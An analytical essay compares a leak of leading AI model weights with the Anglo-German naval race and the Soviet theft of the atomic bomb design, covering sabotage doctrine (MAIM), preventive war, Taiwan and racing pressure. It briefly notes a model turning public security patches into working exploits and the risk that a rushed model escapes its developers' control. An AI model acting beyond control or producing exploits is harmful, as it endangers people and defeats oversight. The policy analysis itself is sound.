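Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent in October 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure compares scores on a public test, where a DeepSeek model got 81.1 and Anthropic's got 83.4. DeepSeek's shortfall from a perfect 100 was about 14 per cent larger than Anthropic's. Neither percentage can be converted into months. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by September. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models on cyber tasks.

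A reasonable range for the gap in 2026 as a whole is four to eight months, and the gap may now be growing. According to Tom's Hardware, limits on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen it to nine months.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and steals the leader's best model. At first the stolen model is six months ahead of anything the follower could have built. Three months later it is only three months ahead of the follower's own work, and after six months it is no better than what the follower can build itself. By then the leader is six months ahead again. If the follower needs two months to get the stolen model running well, it benefits for four months instead of six.

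Several things could make the benefit last longer. The published estimates compare models by release date, but companies often finish a model months before releasing it, and a thief could take it then. A thief that got in again every three months would never be more than about three months behind. If the stolen model sped up the thief's own research, some of the gain would remain after the model was out of date.

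An outdated model can also still do damage, because the leader's next model does not make the old one less dangerous to people whose software is out of date. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, despite its lag, could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

### The dreadnought and the file

The table compares a stolen model with Nassau, the first German dreadnought. The time needed to get a stolen model running is a rough guess, because no one who has stolen a model has published how long it took.

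| | Nassau | Stolen weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | About £1.8 million, and about as much again for each further ship | Very little for the file, but the thief pays for computing whenever it uses the model |
| Speed | About four years from giving up the older designs | Perhaps days or weeks, if the thief has suitable chips |
| Visibility to the rival | High, though the British misjudged how fast the yards were working | Low, since the original stays where it was |
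| Need for industry | Steelworks, gun factories, shipyards and larger docks before the first ship could sail | About one server to begin with, and data centres and skilled staff for wide use or a successor |
| How fast the copy ages | British ships with 13.5-inch guns outclassed it after about two years, but it still fought at Jutland in 1916 | It falls behind with the leader's next model, and the thief's own work catches up with it in about four to eight months |

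Germany needed its industry before it could build a single dreadnought, whereas a thief could start with a finished AI model and need the industry only later. Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex modern weapons are hard to copy therefore applies to the data centres and the know-how, but hardly at all to the weights. The British could see that Germany was building ships, but the first visible sign of a stolen model might be a rival's sudden improvement, which could equally come from the rival's own research.

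The best-known theft that did shorten a rival's path is that of the American atomic bomb design. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the theft saved two or three years. The Soviet Union still needed four years because it first had to find enough uranium, build a reactor to make plutonium and build a plant to extract it. Its physicists were also good enough to check the stolen information, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Stolen weights would give a thief more at the start than Fuchs gave Moscow, because they are a working product rather than a description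 of one. A shortage of chips could then hold the thief back much as a shortage of uranium held back the Soviet Union. A stolen model would also become outdated faster than the bomb design did, since a four-year-old model would be far behind current ones, while the 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949.

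## What the case suggests about war risk after an AI leak

American companies make the best AI models and Chinese companies follow, so people most often imagine a leak as a Chinese theft from an American company. China would then match the United States for a few months, but with fewer chips to run the model on. Nobody knows whether this would make war more likely. Bellin has compared the naval race with the present rivalry between the American and Chinese navies, but no one appears to have published a comparison with stolen AI models, so any lesson drawn from battleships is an untested inference.

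Most writers on AI strategy start from the fear that one country could build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, and use it to dominate every other country. The naval race raised no equivalent fear, since Dreadnought gave Britain a better battleship but did not threaten Germany's existence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a country get its way in every field indefinitely. They think such an advantage may well be impossible, because the country would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level. But a rival that believed it was possible might go to war to prevent it.

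A leak would therefore give the leader more reason to fear the follower, and the follower less reason to fear the leader.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In January 2027 of the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research. OpenBrain tells only a few dozen officials what the model can do. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, China has put its new chips into one huge data centre but is falling behind in software, so it steals Agent-2's weights.

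OpenBrain notices the theft in February and tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model, but they do little damage because much of China's AI computing is not connected to outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and a month after the theft OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3. By May, officials believe the weights are safe, though one spy is still passing research methods to Beijing. As of June, the two countries are not at war.

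AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in its scenario. The scenario is not evidence of what governments would do, but it is useful because it traces the consequences of one theft, and several of those consequences have parallels before 1914.

### Whether the leader would strike

Britain had years in which it could have destroyed the German fleet before the fleet grew dangerous. The table compares Britain's position with that of an American government that has just discovered a theft of AI capability.

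| | Britain and the German fleet after 1900 | The United States and a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the rival is ready | Twenty years or more, on Tirpitz's plan | Perhaps weeks to run the model, and months to build a better one |
| Target | Ships in a few known harbours | Data centres, since the thief can keep copies of the file anywhere |
| What an attack would leave | The shipyards, the steelworks and the navy law | The file, the engineers and probably many of the chips |
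| Likely reply | A war with the strongest army in Europe | Possibly nuclear war |

The American position is worse than Britain's was on every point of comparison. Britain had an easier target and more time, yet its cabinet is not known to have discussed an attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an AI race as extremely dangerous but gives several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

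Rendall and his co-authors do not rule out war after an AI leak. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles so close by. They think a government might take such a risk again, especially if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1964.

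A theft would weaken one of these doubts, because stealing a model does not look harmless and would give the leader a grievance to act on. But it would also make an attack less useful, since the stolen file would survive. Two nuclear powers would also lose so much by fighting that, by Powell's test, only an enormous shift in power would make war unavoidable. A model that will soon be out of date could hardly cause such a shift unless the thief could use it to start advancing much faster. An American military strike over the theft of a model like today's therefore seems very unlikely. Sabotage by cyberattack, which the president in *AI 2027* chooses, is cheaper and easier to deny.

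### The follower's reason to strike

The same calculation looks different to a country that expects its rival to dominate it. Hendrycks, who directs an AI safety research centre, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods that could range from secretly spoiling a training run to attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

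Other writers are less confident. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but notes that the scheme relies on assumptions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, titled their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". According to Patell and Guest, published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

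A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the government making it can tell when the project is close to success. The naval race suggests that this is hard to judge, since the British misjudged German building times by about a year even after touring the shipyards. A government that made a similar mistake about an AI project might attack a harmless one or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one.

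A country that fears a rival's lead in AI can steal the rival's technology instead of attacking. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma. If foreign spies could steal its work, rivals could keep pace and the United States would gain little, but if the project were secure, rivals might attack it before it was finished. They use this as an argument against racing, but it also implies that a leak could help keep the peace, because a government with its own copy of the leader's best model has less reason to bomb the leader's data centres.

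Patell and Guest offer some support for this. They note that a rival may be less alarmed by an American advantage if it expects to catch up eventually. The United States would then need to reassure it only for a limited time. The time limit matters because a promise not to abuse overwhelming power is hard to believe. A country with such power might lose little by breaking its word, and the officials who made the promise might have left office or changed their minds. A stolen copy would give the rival some protection that did not depend on American promises.

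A leak might calm the follower for a few months but leave it more frightened afterwards. A copy loses most of its value within months, and a leader that discovers a theft will try to prevent the next one. In *AI 2027*, preventing another theft is the White House's first priority, and a month later China's copy is already inferior to a model it has not managed to steal. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that an attack becomes more tempting at that point. They add that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

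Katzke and Futerman also describe the choice between racing and holding back as a game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. By their description, a country that races alone should get 2 and the one it leaves behind 0, although these two numbers are swapped in their table. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. A country therefore does better to hold back if p is greater than 1/9.

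Easy theft would change these payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth only 1.5, because others will soon steal the result, and being left behind is worth 0.5. Holding back is then better if p is above one in eighteen, so restraint requires less trust. But discovering a theft would also reduce trust. If the leader's estimate of p fell from one in five to one in twenty, it would race, even though racing had become less rewarding. These figures are invented, and people who favour racing would dispute that restraint by both sides is worth five times as much as winning. The example shows only that a leak can push the leader towards either restraint or racing.

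### A gap nobody can measure

In 1909 Britain and Germany agreed on what a dreadnought was, and by 1912 the British could count the finished ships. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about which country was stronger. After a leak, the leader would also have to guess how many copies the thief was running and whether it had used them to build something better.

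A leader that overestimates a thief may build more data centres than it needs, as Britain did with ships after the scare of 1909. An unnoticed theft would instead lead it to underestimate its rival, much as Russia underestimated Japan in 1904. It would believe it was six months ahead when the two were level, and it might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. Rendall and his co-authors warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it.

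A leaked AI model can deter the leading state only after that state learns of the leak. The state that stole the model could reveal it to correct the leader's mistaken view of the thief's capability, but the leader would then look for the spy or faulty computer behind the leak. Tirpitz had no such problem, because the German navy laws were public.

### Outbuilding the copy

Britain answered the German fleet by building more ships, and this part of the naval story fits AI best. The American lead in AI supercomputers, about five to one in early 2025, was much bigger than Britain's lead over Germany in naval spending. A country with a lead that large can usually replace a stolen model with a better one, so it has little need to fight. The fictional company OpenBrain does so in a month, though with an AI workforce that no real company yet has.

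Haste is more dangerous with AI than it was with battleships. If Churchill's untested 15-inch guns had failed, he would have had five bad ships. A developer that rushes a very capable model may lose control of it and be unable to stop it from acting in ways nobody intended. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety, but a leak would remove much of that lead.

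Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds one. A leak would raise the chance of a Chinese superintelligence without lowering the risk of losing control. If that chance rose to 40 per cent, the government would accept any risk of losing control below 40 per cent.

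They also say that one of the few things that might stop China from attacking an American project is believing it could win the race itself. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. If they are right, a leak that made war less likely by bringing the two sides level would make an accident more likely.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, by Paul Scharre, warns that armed forces may put AI systems into service before testing them properly, and that a failure could start or widen a conflict. It draws a comparison with the American V-22 aircraft, whose developers were short of time and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The time pressure came largely from a funding deadline, and a foreign rival with a stolen model would probably add more pressure.

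A leak would also encourage secrecy, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Rendall and his co-authors expect that a race would limit public debate and cooperation between countries on safety research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees need security clearances after the theft, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and AI safety sympathisers, fearing that the sympathisers will tell outsiders what it is doing.

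### Taiwan and other allies

The naval race drew Britain into protecting the French coast. The corresponding place in an AI rivalry is Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country that stole the best model but had too few chips would value chips more than before, and the leader would guard its own more carefully because they were its main remaining advantage.

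Rendall and his co-authors think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Bellin lists a small state whose fate could start a war as one of the similarities between the two naval rivalries. But the dispute over Taiwan is much older than the competition in AI, just as Britain's interest in Belgium was older than the German fleet. A war over Taiwan could also cut off chips to both sides, so both have a good reason to avoid one. A leak would probably make an existing crisis worse rather than create a new one.

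Allies might know very little about a rivalry that endangers them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the British government's testing institute before deploying them, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3.

### The side that keeps losing

Bönker argues that defeat in the naval race made German leaders more reckless, and something similar could happen with AI. A Chinese government that could not get enough chips might conclude that it would never catch up. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race for extremely powerful AI in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked. However, the players did not have to live through the war, and the rules told them that the technology would transform the world.

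Theft is a less drastic response to falling behind than war, and China chooses it in *AI 2027*. The German evidence also gives little reason to expect a country to start a war because it has lost one technological contest. Moltke wanted war soon because of the Russian army, not because Germany had lost the naval race. Losing the AI race would be like Moltke's problem only if a leader in Beijing believed that AI would decide everything else, including the safety of China's nuclear weapons.

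### Whether AI is an arms race

Politicians were talking about an AI arms race well before ChatGPT was released. In 2019, Foreign Policy quoted Andrew Yang, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, as saying that the United States was potentially losing one to China. Scharre objects that AI is a technology with many uses, like electricity, rather than a weapon. He expects most of the long-term advantage to come from using it throughout the economy.

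He also applies Wallace's test of abnormally fast growth in military spending, which has a threshold of 10 per cent a year. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition". These figures leave out private spending, which is much larger. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Whether AI spending meets Wallace's threshold therefore depends on whether a company's general-purpose model counts as an armament.

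*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier work, finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that there could be one in its military uses. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, objects even to the word "race" because it implies a finish line and a winner.

There is also some doubt about whether the United States and China are both racing. Rendall and his co-authors quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors find nothing like the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China on certain conditions. But they think China might start racing if it came to believe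 the Americans were.

A proven theft would make these objections less persuasive to the government whose model was stolen. Scharre prefers to call the present competition a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself leave another less safe. A theft could turn that competition into something closer to an arms race, because the leader would know what its rival had taken and would try to regain its lead.

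*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it "genuinely open" whether faster competition in AI makes a great-power war more likely. It says the answer depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and that current evidence may suggest it helps defenders more. It notes that arms races have been most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

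### Where the naval comparison is weakest

Nuclear weapons are the largest difference between the naval race and an AI rivalry. No government in 1914 expected a war to destroy its capital within an hour, and Sample found no statistical link between arms races and war after 1945. The naval race may therefore make an AI rivalry look more dangerous than it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that advanced AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even those devised by a superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

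Ownership also differs, since the Royal Navy belonged to the British government, whereas private companies own the leading American models. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A leak could affect both. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is about a month ahead of its American competitors and DeepCent is more than six months behind. If DeepCent stole OpenBrain's model, it would overtake every other American company, giving those companies their own reasons to hurry.

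Foreign governments may not distinguish much between a private company's AI project and a government's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated this private firm's achievement as a sign of American national power. Other countries could therefore blame Washington for a project it did not control and could not slow down as easily as Churchill could have cancelled a battleship.

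A battleship was useful only for war or for threatening one, but a country that stole an AI model could use it mainly to write software and run businesses. The leading country might not notice any military effect for years. That would give both governments more time to adjust, unless the model was good enough at hacking or weapons research to matter immediately.

The naval race is also a single case, and the war that followed it began mainly for other reasons. The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design is closer to an AI leak in some ways, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war afterwards. But that is a single case too, and the American government did not learn of Klaus Fuchs's spying until after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.
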